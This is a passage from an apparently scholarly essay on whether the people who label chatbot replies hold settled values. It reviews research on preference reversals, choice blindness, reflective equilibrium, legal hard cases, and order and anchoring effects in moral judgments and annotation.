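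The overseer may think first of the son's relief when asked "Which reply is better?" and of deception when asked "Which reply should we reject?" A developer cannot easily correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the effect of order can depend on timing. When Hoch left a delay between the lists and the prediction, the second list had more influence than the first.

Questions can also have lasting effects. Weber and Johnson describe research in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. In another study, students who had said they would vote were more likely to do so, although they did not remember being asked. These results challenge the assumption that questioning leaves preferences unchanged. They do not show that people had no inclination beforehand, since a question about voting may strengthen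 an existing one.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Asking overseers to explain their answers may not show whether they held a settled value, because people can sincerely explain choices they never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first demonstrated it in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. Three times per participant, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

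Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps when they happened. Counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the detection rate was at most 26%. When participants missed a swap, they explained why they preferred the face in front of them, and some mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings.

People may have weak preferences about attractiveness, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people a paper survey of 12 statements, which covered either general moral principles or current controversies, and asked them to rate their agreement with each on a nine-point scale. Two of the statements were on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page, exposing the opposite statements underneath. For example, if someone had agreed that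 governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism, their mark now indicated agreement that this should be permitted.

The researchers asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their positions. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. More than half argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

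Participants who failed to notice a swap may still have had moral opinions. They may have forgotten which number they circled, or read the altered statement carelessly. Their own marks on the page also looked like excellent evidence of their opinions, and it is reasonable to trust that over a vague memory. Some may have noticed the swap and been too embarrassed to say so. And 31% of participants caught both reversals, which would be hard to explain if nobody had a view to compare with the page.

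The experiments cast more doubt on using explanations as evidence. If people can fluently defend a position they rejected minutes earlier, an overseer's fluent explanation for preferring one reply does not show that the reasons she gives led her to prefer it. Researchers have since tried similar swaps on people who judge AI outputs.

### Whether markets remove the inconsistency

Defenders of settled preferences can point out that reversals sometimes disappear. Slovic himself reports that Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, and later James Cox and David Grether, eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Plott's hypothesis would predict this.

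Chu and Chu ran a money pump on anyone whose choices between bets conflicted with the prices they put on them. Loomes and colleagues recount that people who lost money this way quickly became consistent, and stayed consistent when they met new pairs of bets. In later experiments by other economists, this consistency carried over to hypothetical questions about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People could also learn to be consistent from an explanation of money pumps, without losing anything.

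People did learn, but it is less clear what they learned. They became consistent mainly by lowering their prices for the riskier bet, which would make sense if their choices had been right and their prices too high. However, they also lowered their prices for other low-probability gambles that were not part of any such pair, so some of them may just have become warier of long shots.

In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) report that repeated auctions reduced preference reversals but did not completely remove them. Reversals appeared in the first round whether or not money was at stake. After five rounds, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and the usual reversal was no longer more common than its opposite. People who priced the bets individually, outside the auction, began with similar results but ended with different ones, which suggests that repetition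 was not enough without the market. But Loomes and colleagues note that participants' asking prices in this experiment were also affected by shaping, the influence of prices they had already seen.

Loomes and colleagues controlled for shaping in their own experiment. They had 175 students take part in repeated auctions for a safer bet and a riskier one, then choose between the two bets.

| Auction | Round | Chose safer bet, priced riskier one higher | Chose riskier bet, priced safer one higher |
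|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling | 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying | 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying | 6 | 41 | 12 |

The imbalance shrank in the selling auctions, but the total number of reversals rose from 59 to 61. Almost nothing changed in the buying auctions.

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that a moderate amount of market experience eliminated the usual reversal, but further experience produced the opposite one. If the market were helping people discover a fixed ordering, their bids should have settled once they matched it. Braga and colleagues disagree with Loomes and colleagues about the mechanism, because they found little sign that bids followed earlier prices. Instead, people cut their bids after bad outcomes, and repeated cuts can take bids past the point of consistency and into the opposite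 reversal.

Annotation lacks most of what made these markets effective, because overseers get little feedback and aren't penalized for inconsistency. They usually move on to new scenarios and seldom see the same pair of replies in a different format. The feedback they get typically concerns whether they followed the guidelines or agreed with their colleagues, and they can do both while contradicting themselves.

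A developer could copy part of the market treatment by showing an overseer her conflicting answers and asking her to reconcile them. People learned readily from an explanation of money pumps, so this might well make her labels more consistent. But that would not prove that she had rediscovered an earlier preference, because she could have built her answers around an arbitrary first one, a pattern known as coherent arbitrariness.

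### How much people construct

The construction view has a strong and a weak version. The strong version claims that people have no relevant value before they are asked. The weak version claims that people have values, but that these leave more than one answer open, and the way the question is asked helps determine which one people give.

Some writers come close to the strong claim. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested that a decision-maker may have nothing to maximise, because people have many goals that no common scale can measure. But Krantz's point is about the lack of a single ordering, and his decision-maker still has goals before anyone questions her.

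The reversal experiments also depend on people having such goals. Everyone in the casino presumably wanted to win more chips and to win more often. If one bet had offered better odds and a bigger prize for the same possible loss, hardly anyone would have chosen the other or priced it higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic got reversals by pairing bets that were equal on average, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a bigger prize, so that people's existing wishes did not determine which bet to prefer.

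An earlier experiment by Slovic supports a similar conclusion. People adjusted pairs of options until the two seemed equally good, such as two baseball players with different batting averages and numbers of home runs. In a later session they chose between the options they had matched, and they tended to choose the one that was better on the more important attribute. Their choices should have been scattered if nothing had been fixed beforehand. They apparently had a stable view of which attribute mattered more, but not of how much more it mattered.

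Loomes and colleagues discuss an explanation of reversals that shows how the weak claim could work. People may have a range of acceptable prices for a bet and name one from within it. The safer bet that Loomes and colleagues used gave an 81% chance of winning £4, so few people would value it above £4. The riskier bet gave a 19% chance of winning £18, which leaves room for much higher prices. Suppose a student thinks the safer bet is worth between £2.50 and £3.75 and the riskier one between £2 and £7. If she picks each price at random from its range, she will price the riskier bet higher about 78% of the time, even if she would always choose the safer one. The ranges exist before the question and may never change, but her prices still contradict her choices, usually in the same direction.

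The evidence supports the weak claim much better than the strong one. Weber and Johnson take a similar middle position, in which people neither build preferences from nothing each time nor have them fully formed beforehand. The strong claim may still be true of questions on which a person has no view. To show that it is true generally, researchers would have to find that changing how a question is asked can lead people to almost any answer, even when one option is better in every respect they care about.

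In the case of the dead father, the weak claim implies that no reasonable way of asking would make the overseer prefer a reply that mocks the user's grief. But whether she prefers the imitation or the offer to help with a letter may well depend on the answer format. The philosopher Douglas MacLean considered a similar problem in medicine. He argued that if a doctor's way of presenting treatments helps form the patient's preference, the doctor cannot leave the whole decision to the patient by asking what she wants. MacLean thought doctors should accept that they have this influence and use it consciously, without dominating the patient. A developer who picks the answer format for a conflict between honesty and comfort is in much the same position.

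## The view that questioning completes unsettled values

On the third view, when an overseer's values don't settle a case, she can legitimately decide it by thinking it through, and her decision then becomes part of what she values. If her answer changes along the way, neither answer has to be a mistake, because she may have been making up her mind.

This view accepts the weak version of the construction claim but adds that some ways of reaching an answer are better than others. An overseer who compares several cases and weighs the arguments seems to have decided something, while one whose answer depended on how the rating scale was labelled does not, even if both stick to their answers afterwards. Defenders have to explain what makes the two different.

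### Revising principles and judgments against each other

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the basic method in the 1950s, when he asked how anyone could justify a rule of logic. He answered that people test their rules and the inferences they accept against each other, giving up a rule if it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls extended this method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

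Suppose the overseer in the case of the dead father starts with the principle that a chatbot should never say anything it knows to be false. This rules out imitating the father. But the son knows that his father is dead and that he is talking to a program, so the imitation would not deceive him. On reflection, the overseer thinks it would be all right, so she changes the principle: a chatbot should never try to make users believe something it knows to be false.

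She then tries the new principle on other cases. It still forbids telling a user that his failing business is sound. It allows the chatbot to write a murderer's false alibi for a novelist, which the old principle would have forbidden. She used to accept comforting a dying patient with true statements that leave him expecting to recover, but the new principle condemns this. She decides that the principle is right and that she was wrong about the patient, so the hard case, by changing her principle, has also changed her judgment of a different case.

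Rawls distinguished narrow and wide versions of the method. In the narrow version, a person mostly makes her existing opinions consistent. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant facts. If she learned that imitations of the dead tend to prolong grief, for example, she might forbid them even though they deceive nobody. Rawls preferred the wide version, although he doubted that anyone could complete it.

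Ordinary annotation leaves out most of this method. An overseer who marks the better reply does not state a principle, and often cannot revise an earlier label after a later case changes her mind. OpenAI came closer when it revised its Model Spec in response to survey participants' rankings. To complete the method, it would also have needed to ask participants whether the Spec's principles gave them reason to change their rankings.

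### Whether judges find the law or make it

Legal philosophers have debated a similar question about judges. H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to a car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a bicycle or a toy car. Hart thought that rules have a core of settled meaning with debatable cases around it, and that judges who decide the debatable cases have to use discretion and so make new law.

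Ronald Dworkin disagreed. Shapiro (2007), in *The “Hart-Dworkin” Debate*, explains Dworkin's argument through *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, a New Jersey case about whether a carmaker was liable to a plaintiff who was injured by a defective car but had signed a waiver. The court found no explicit rule that let it ignore the waiver, but it ruled for the plaintiff anyway, citing principles such as carmakers' special obligation in how they build and sell cars. For Dworkin, a rule that applies to a case decides it, while principles have weight and can conflict. A judge has to use her judgment to weigh them, but she is still applying the law because the principles are already part of it.

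Shapiro points out that Hart never claimed that law consists only of rules in Dworkin's sense. The part of the dispute relevant to overseers is whether existing principles and their weights settle a hard case before anyone decides it.

If an overseer's values resemble the law as Dworkin saw it, the weights she gives to honesty and comfort already determine an answer about the grieving son. She may need an hour to work it out, and if two careful attempts disagree, at least one is mistaken. If her values resemble the law as Hart saw it, they rule out mocking the son but do not determine a single answer, so two careful attempts may disagree without either being wrong. Slovic's matching experiment supports Hart's picture for fine trade-offs, since people's exact weights seemed unsettled. Dworkin could reply that the participants had not thought hard enough.

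### How a vivid case can distort a principle

Thinking about a hard case can also produce a bad principle. Judges in common-law countries make rules for future cases while deciding a particular dispute. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that this is often a disadvantage, although lawyers traditionally consider it an advantage because the dispute shows how a rule would work in practice. A judge tends to assume that the case in front of her is typical because it is the easiest to picture, and she wants to reach the right result for the people involved. She may therefore write a rule that suits them but works badly for others. Schauer thinks the problem would arise whether judges make the law or find it.

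One of Schauer's examples is *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), in which the US Supreme Court had to spell out what kinds of expert testimony courts should admit. The expert blamed a defect in design and manufacture for the failure of a bald tyre with several poor repairs. Schauer thinks the Court wrote a rule for bogus experts without any serious data on how common they are. He acknowledges that his examples show only that such distortion happens, and that they may not be representative.

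The grieving son is a sympathetic user who understands what he is asking for. A principle that fits him will also cover people who want the chatbot to speak as an ex-wife or a living celebrity, and the overseer may not have thought about those cases.

Searching for edge cases can make this worse. Schauer notes that a rule may be very good if it gives the right result 99% of the time, but that judges who see only the other 1% will probably think it needs changing. Suppose a principle gives the right answer in 990 out of 1,000 scenarios, and a developer shows an overseer 20 scenarios that include all 10 failures. She sees the principle fail in half of them. Unless she knows how the developer picked the scenarios, she may well replace the principle with a worse one.

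Shahshahani (2021), in *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, uses a mathematical model to separate several meanings of "hard". A case may be a close call, its outcome may matter a great deal, or it may involve a special hardship that the law cannot take into account. In the model, closeness and importance make a bad rule more likely only when there is also a special hardship that the court wants to relieve. If overseers are like courts in this respect, the edge cases to worry about are those with an emotionally moving detail that no workable principle could include.

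The model also implies, surprisingly, that a litigator with modest influence over which cases reach the court improves the law compared with random selection, even if her preferred rule is far from the ideal one. She avoids cases that would move the law away from her preferred rule, and many of these would also move it away from the ideal rule. An algorithm that selects cases for their uncertainty does not filter them in this way. However, the model assumes that an ideal rule exists and that the court knows it. It shows how a case can pull someone away from a fixed objective, so it reveals little about an overseer who has yet to form one.

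### Practice with hard choices

If thinking through hard cases completes people's values, their answers should become more consistent as they think through more cases. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested this with unpleasant noises, with which they expected people to have no prior experience. The noises varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned, and participants were told that most of their pay depended on their points. Some of the 84 students began with 20 hard choices that required them to trade off these features. Others began with 20 easy choices between noises that were equally loud and long but earned different numbers of points. Two more groups only heard the noises or read descriptions of them. Everyone then made 45 choices between new noises and finally rated all of those noises.

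Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often students contradicted themselves by choosing a noise and later rating it below the alternative. They conclude that preferences settled fastest after hard choices, although the groups did not differ significantly in total contradictions. Students' confidence in their later choices differed more clearly. It was highest among those who had practised on easy choices and lowest among those who had practised on hard ones.

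This makes it harder to defend Rawls's proposal to exclude hesitant judgments. An overseer may hesitate over a trade-off because she has noticed a difficulty that a more confident overseer has missed. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected for a different reason. He thought that hesitant judgments might well be rejected during reflection, but that this was no reason to exclude them from the start.

In another of Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments, 39 students made 12 choices from sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens. They picked an oven that they later rated below another in the set in 60% of their first six choices and 49% of their last six. They also chose faster and became surer of how much price, capacity and power mattered to them. But random choices would contradict the ratings about 67% of the time, so the students began close to chance and still contradicted their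 ratings in about half of their later choices. The later choices were also closer in time to the ratings, which could account for some of the improvement.

Even a large improvement would not show that the students would have reached the same preferences by another route. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish consolidating a preference, in which a person becomes surer of how much each feature matters, from acquiring a taste, in which the importance of a feature changes. For example, people who began with light, sweet beers may come to prefer bitter ones. Questioning that consolidates an overseer's values narrows the range of answers she would already have accepted, but questioning that gives her a new taste can move her outside that range, so it needs a stronger justification.

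### Which settled view should count

Suppose that before the case of the father, the overseer had considered the case of a man who asked the chatbot to speak as his former wife and say that she regretted leaving him. She might have found this disturbing. When the novelist's request then forced her to relax her original principle, she might have decided instead that a chatbot should say nothing false about a user's own life, even in play. This principle fits her firmest judgments as well as the first one does, but the two conflict on the harder cases.

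| Case | "Never try to make users believe a falsehood" | "Say nothing false about a user's own life" |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a user that his failing business is sound | Wrong | Wrong |
| Writing a murderer's false alibi for a novel | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Speaking as the dead father to a son who knows it is a program | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Giving a dying patient false hope through true statements | Wrong | Acceptable |

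An overseer could sincerely defend either view. Rawls conceded that the "course of reflection itself" might affect the principles a person settles on, but he set the question aside. A developer cannot easily set it aside, because the developer or its algorithm decides which cases overseers see first.

One answer is that the right view is the one she endorses afterwards. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran include a condition of this kind in *Constructive Alignment*. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. All four can change, partly through contact with AI systems, so Kanwal and Tran ask which changes a system may cause. Their condition of reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied a person may be with the whole course of events, as judged by her preferences at the end.

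But the questioning may have shaped those final preferences. The overseer would endorse whichever of the two principles her route led her to. Someone might also endorse values that a chatbot had manipulated them into holding.

Kanwal and Tran add conditions that would prevent some of this. The system should not make a person's factual errors worse. It should also limit how far her preferences diverge, both at each step and in total over time, from where they would have gone under a baseline such as minimal intervention. These limits give less protection in edge cases, where a small shift in weight can reverse the answer. Somebody also has to choose the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran accept that non-intervention is a poor one if a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They concede that their framework cannot determine which changes are improvements without further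 value judgments.

Agreement between different routes would be better evidence. If overseers who met the cases in different orders and answered in different formats all arrived at the same principle, the order or format alone could not explain it. However, the routes might share a bias, for instance if they all used the same vivid stories. One person also cannot take a second route unaffected by the first, so a developer would have to compare groups. That comparison would show what people tend to conclude, not what a particular overseer would have concluded by another route. Routes are also least likely to agree on the cases where the developer most needs an answer. In the table, they agree about the business and the novel, which were never in doubt.

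Rawls himself requires that people be reasonably well informed when they judge, not be frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. This would exclude an overseer who earns a bonus for agreeing with her colleagues. But both routes to the principles in the table could meet these conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study that found order effects even among professional philosophers. The conditions are also hard to apply without taking sides, because if the son's story moves the overseer, it may have upset her or shown her what matters.

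The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that when two people reach different conclusions, they should go back to where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better decision there. An overseer could do this with her two possible routes. If she considered the former wife and the father together, she might decide that putting words in a living person's mouth is worse, and adopt a principle that treats the two cases differently. She might also find nothing wrong with either route, and Scanlon allows that two conflicting views can be equally justified. In that case, her values do leave the question open, and a developer who records one answer as correct is recording a decision it helped make by choosing the route.

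## Does the order of scenarios change the answers?

If thinking hard about difficult cases settles a person's values, professional ethicists should give much the same answers to the cases in any order. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in two experiments, and in both, order changed philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

### Trolley cases for philosophers

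In the switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the push case, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path, which kills him. People who approve of switching but not of pushing can appeal to the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect.

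In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of scenarios to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Besides the trolley cases, they used a pair about luck, in which a drunk driver hits a tree or a girl, and a pair about acts and omissions, in which someone snatches a drowning person's life vest or fails to offer him one. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The table shows how many gave the switch and push cases the same rating.

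| Group | Same rating, switch case first | Same rating, push case first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and expertise in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. The other two pairs also produced order effects of about the same size in philosophers and non-philosophers.

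Participants then said whether they accepted the doctrine of the double effect. Schwitzgebel gives the results in a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012). Among philosophers, 62% of those who had seen the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push case first. When the orders of the trolley and drunk-driving pairs both encouraged people to rate the two cases in a pair differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both orders encouraged equal ratings. Schwitzgebel concluded that some philosophers had let the order influence their verdicts and then chosen a principle to fit those verdicts.

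Perhaps these philosophers had answered too quickly, or had never made up their minds about trolley cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested both possibilities on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and variants of each scenario, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Everyone judged the switch case and one other, either the push case or a "drop" case in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (extremely bad).

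| Case | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Ratings of diverting the boxcar shifted from slightly good to slightly bad when people had just judged one of the other cases. When the switch case came first, 24% of people rated the switch and push cases equally, compared with 45% when the push case came first.

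The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took. Those who reflected also drew more distinctions between the cases, but the order affected them just as much. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, called themselves experts on it, or said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected. The share of ethics professors who rated the two cases equally was 26% in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% among the other philosophers, though the larger effect among ethics professors may be chance. A developer therefore can't avoid order effects by picking overseers who say they have already made up their minds.

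The effect on principles did not reappear in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second. The confidence interval allowed an effect of at most 6 points in the original direction, compared with the 16 points found in the first study. The 70% and 28% in that study also depended partly on the order of the drunk-driving cases, which the researchers had not predicted would affect endorsement of a principle about means and side effects. The choice of scenario still mattered. After the drop case, 32% of philosophers said that harming one person face to face to help several was morally better than doing so less personally, compared with 22% after the push case.

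The evidence that the order of scenarios changes verdicts on particular cases is much stronger than the evidence that it changes general principles. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed that order influences philosophers' verdicts.

### Why the switch case moves and the push case barely does

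Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel noticed in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (2011) that nearly all earlier experiments had found the same asymmetry. Judging the push case first made people less likely to accept diverting the trolley, but judging the diversion first had little effect on whether they accepted pushing. In a 2008 study by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when asked about it first, compared with 78% when asked after the push case. Just under half accepted pushing in either order. Tania Lombrozo also found the asymmetry in 2009 while studying something else, but did not pursue it.

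Wiegmann and colleagues then ran an experiment with 50 people and five cases. They placed three cases between the push case and the switch case, so that each case differed only a little from the one before. Participants rated how much they agreed that the person should act, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely). Agreement with diverting the train averaged 4.08 when that case came first and 2.68 when it came last. Agreement with pushing averaged 2.16 in both orders.

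Only 3 of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push switched to agreeing at any point in the sequence, while 11 of the 17 who began by agreeing to divert the train ended by rejecting the push. As a result, 32% opposed diverting the train when that case came first and 68% opposed it when it came last.

Many researchers explain order effects by people's wish to be consistent. Both actions kill one person to save several, so someone who has condemned pushing may feel obliged to condemn switching too. By the same reasoning, someone who has approved of switching should feel obliged to approve of pushing, but this mostly doesn't happen. Schwitzgebel describes people as digging in their heels when they reach the push case. The consistency explanation therefore works only if people hold their judgment of the push case firmly and can adjust only their judgment of the switch case.

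Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that the push case might have this effect because people usually feel they have to justify a prohibition but not a permission. A participant who forbids pushing may come up with a rule such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which also prohibits the action in every later case. A participant who permits switching may never form a rule. Lanteri's group suggested instead that pushing provokes a strong emotion that reasoning cannot override and that influences later judgments. Similarity between the cases probably matters too. Wiegmann and colleagues think the shift in their experiment was unusually large because the small steps between cases made it hard to see where the rule should stop applying. Their experiment could not determine which of these explanations is right.

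More recent experiments suggest that consistency cannot be the whole explanation. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) asked 199 people to judge whether a patient could lawfully end his life in hospital and donate his organs. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 62% of those who saw his case first granted the application, compared with 39% of those who had already judged the same application from a patient with depression. The depression case did not become more acceptable when it came second.

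That result fits the trolley pattern, but the result of a lifeboat study does not. About 200 people acted as jurors in a case where starving sailors had killed and eaten one of their crew. In one version, the captain and the mate killed the apprentice in his sleep. In the other, the crew drew lots and the captain lost. People rated the apprentice's killers as less reasonable when they had judged the milder case, about the lots, first (36 out of 100 instead of 52). A wish to be consistent should have raised that rating. Yet 61% of the jurors said that the first case had not influenced them.

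A developer might open a session with a shocking scenario to get the overseer's attention, such as a con man who has a chatbot impersonate a widow's dead husband to get at her savings. The overseer will condemn this wherever it appears in the session. But if the next scenario is the son who wants to hear his dead father forgive him, she may condemn that too, although she might have allowed it had she seen it first. If every session opens this way, every overseer's labels will contain the same shift.

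Answers seem to shift less when the milder case comes first. In the experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, people who started with the switch case gave ratings close to those of separate groups who judged each case alone. This doesn't show that isolated judgments are correct, and the lifeboat study shows that a mild case can sometimes make a later one look worse.

### Whether the first case teaches something

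An overseer may have good reason to change her answer because of an earlier case. The con man might alert her to a risk she would have overlooked in the son's case, such as criminals using the same feature to deceive people. Horne and Livengood defend order effects on these grounds in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017). They distinguish updating effects, measured by recording each answer as people go along, from genuine ordering effects, measured after everyone has seen every case.

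Horne and Livengood argue that an updating effect alone is no reason to distrust a judgment, because the earlier case may be relevant to the later one. Anyone who distrusted all judgments that depend on the order of experience would also have to distrust perception, memory and testimony. Horne and Livengood don't claim that people who update in this way end up with reliable judgments.

This reply fits many of the experiments, since most of them record answers along the way, often from people who may never have thought about such cases before. Learning could also explain the lifeboat result. Someone who has read about a crew drawing lots knows there was a fairer alternative to killing the apprentice in his sleep. However, when the legal researchers used other ways to draw people's attention to the information they thought caused the order effects, the effects did not reappear.

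The philosophers' answers are harder to explain. In 2015, 77% of them already knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine of the double effect, so reading the push case again could hardly have taught them much. Participants in the reflection group were also told to think of variants before answering, which gave them a chance to anticipate the next case. The push case may have reminded the philosophers of considerations they knew about but did not have in mind. If so, their answers depended on what they happened to be thinking about, much as the construction view predicts.

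Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave their participants choices between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. People took the risk much more often when the description gave the number who would die than when it gave the number who would be saved. After answering one problem, they became more likely to choose the same option on the next, which used the opposite description. It is hard to see what they could have learned from the first problem that would apply to the second, since the two descriptions are normally considered equivalent.

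If people are only learning from the cases, those who have seen the same ones should end up agreeing. The best evidence that they don't is the gap between 70% and 28% in endorsement of the doctrine, because all the philosophers had read the same scenarios before answering. That would be an ordering effect in Horne and Livengood's sense. But the gap comes from the least secure part of the 2012 study, so the updating reply remains a reasonable account of how people new to the cases respond.

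### Order in annotation work

Annotators usually label long runs of items, most of them less dramatic than trolley problems. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) looked for correlations between neighbouring labels in three datasets and found that a poor item could either raise or lower the score of the next one.

Part of the effect comes from learning how to use the scale. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored five items in every possible order. Scores for different items were closer together at the start of a sequence. The two worst items scored lower the later they appeared, and the best item scored somewhat higher. The researchers think workers rate cautiously at first in case something more extreme is coming. This kind of learning is harmless, but it means an overseer's early scores understate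 how much she distinguishes between replies.

The order of questions about a single item can matter too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes earlier work in which people marked tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They marked 40.0% of the tweets as offensive when both questions were on one screen, but 33.8% under one of the question orders the researchers tested. Some of that gap may come from the screen layout.

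There is little recent evidence on whether order changes people's answers. One annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores to texts that followed several highly subjective ones. This is one person's impression, and because each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, the effect of order is hard to separate from other sources of disagreement.

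*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) has better data, although from only two annotators, who marked rhetorical contrasts in research papers as annoying or not. Each labelled 80 items twice without being told that items were repeated. The first annotator gave the same label 76% of the time and the second 84%, and the changes showed no clear direction. The first annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the work. The second annotator's rate for recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch. The day seems to have mattered more than the position in the queue.

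Order also affects AI overseers' answers. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), models scored business ventures on eight criteria. When the researchers listed the criteria in a different order, scores shifted significantly on five of the eight for GPT-5 and on all eight for the older GPT-4o.

A reply's position within a comparison, on the left or the right, can also affect the verdict, separately from the order of scenarios. Researchers can measure this by showing the same two replies in both arrangements. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, the models chose whichever reply came first in both arrangements in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. They kept the same verdict after a swap only 64.8% of the time. The preference for the first reply was strongest in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B.

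There is less evidence of this bias in people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering multiple-choice questions with four shuffled options picked the first one 20.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But those questions had correct answers, so they reveal little about preferences.

A developer can largely cancel left-right bias by showing each pair both ways round and averaging the results. This doesn't work for the order of scenarios, because an overseer who has seen them in one order can't come to them fresh in another. Giving different overseers different orders keeps the order from shifting every label in the same direction, but each overseer's answers still depend on the order she saw.

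### Which judgments move, and by how much

The moral and legal experiments used different scales, so changes in the average rating are easier to compare as a share of each scale's full range.

| Case judged later | Judged before it | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Switch (2015) | Push or drop | 17% towards disapproval |
| Push (2015) | Switch | 5% towards approval |
| Drop (2015) | Switch | 8% towards approval |
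| Switch, last of five | Push and three others | 28% towards disapproval |
| Push, last of five | Switch and three others | None |
| Patient with multiple sclerosis | Patient with depression | 15% towards disapproval |
| Patient with depression | Patient with multiple sclerosis | 6% towards disapproval (may be chance) |
| Sailors who killed the apprentice | Sailors who drew lots | 15% towards disapproval |
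| Sailors who drew lots | Sailors who killed the apprentice | 5% towards disapproval (may be chance) |

In almost every pair, order shifted ratings more for the case whose average rating, when judged first, was nearer the middle of the scale. The exception is the switch and drop cases, whose averages when judged first were equally far from the middle. An average near the middle can mean that people are unsure or that they are firmly divided. If they had been firmly divided, order would not have shifted their ratings this much, so many of them were probably unsure.

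For these contested cases, changing the order typically moved the average answer by about 15% of the scale, and by nearly twice as much when a series of small steps led up to the case. These shifts reversed the majority verdict on the patient with multiple sclerosis and on diverting the train. Firmly held judgments moved by at most 8%. The annotation studies give no comparable figure for conflicts between values because their items were mostly routine.

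## Do first answers anchor later ones, and for how long?

An overseer's first answer in a session may influence her later ones even if the first scenario taught her nothing. The simplest evidence comes from anchoring, in which considering a number shifts a person's later judgment toward it. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether African countries made up more or less than the percentage it landed on of the United Nations, and then asked for their best estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who had considered 10% and 45% among those who had considered 65%.

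Those people were guessing at a fact. An anchor that changed what people want would be a bigger problem for a developer, because there would be no correct answer to check the labels against.

### Bids that followed a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed six products to 55 MBA students. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. Either answer could be binding, so the students had a reason to be honest. The table gives their average bids for four of the products.

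| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
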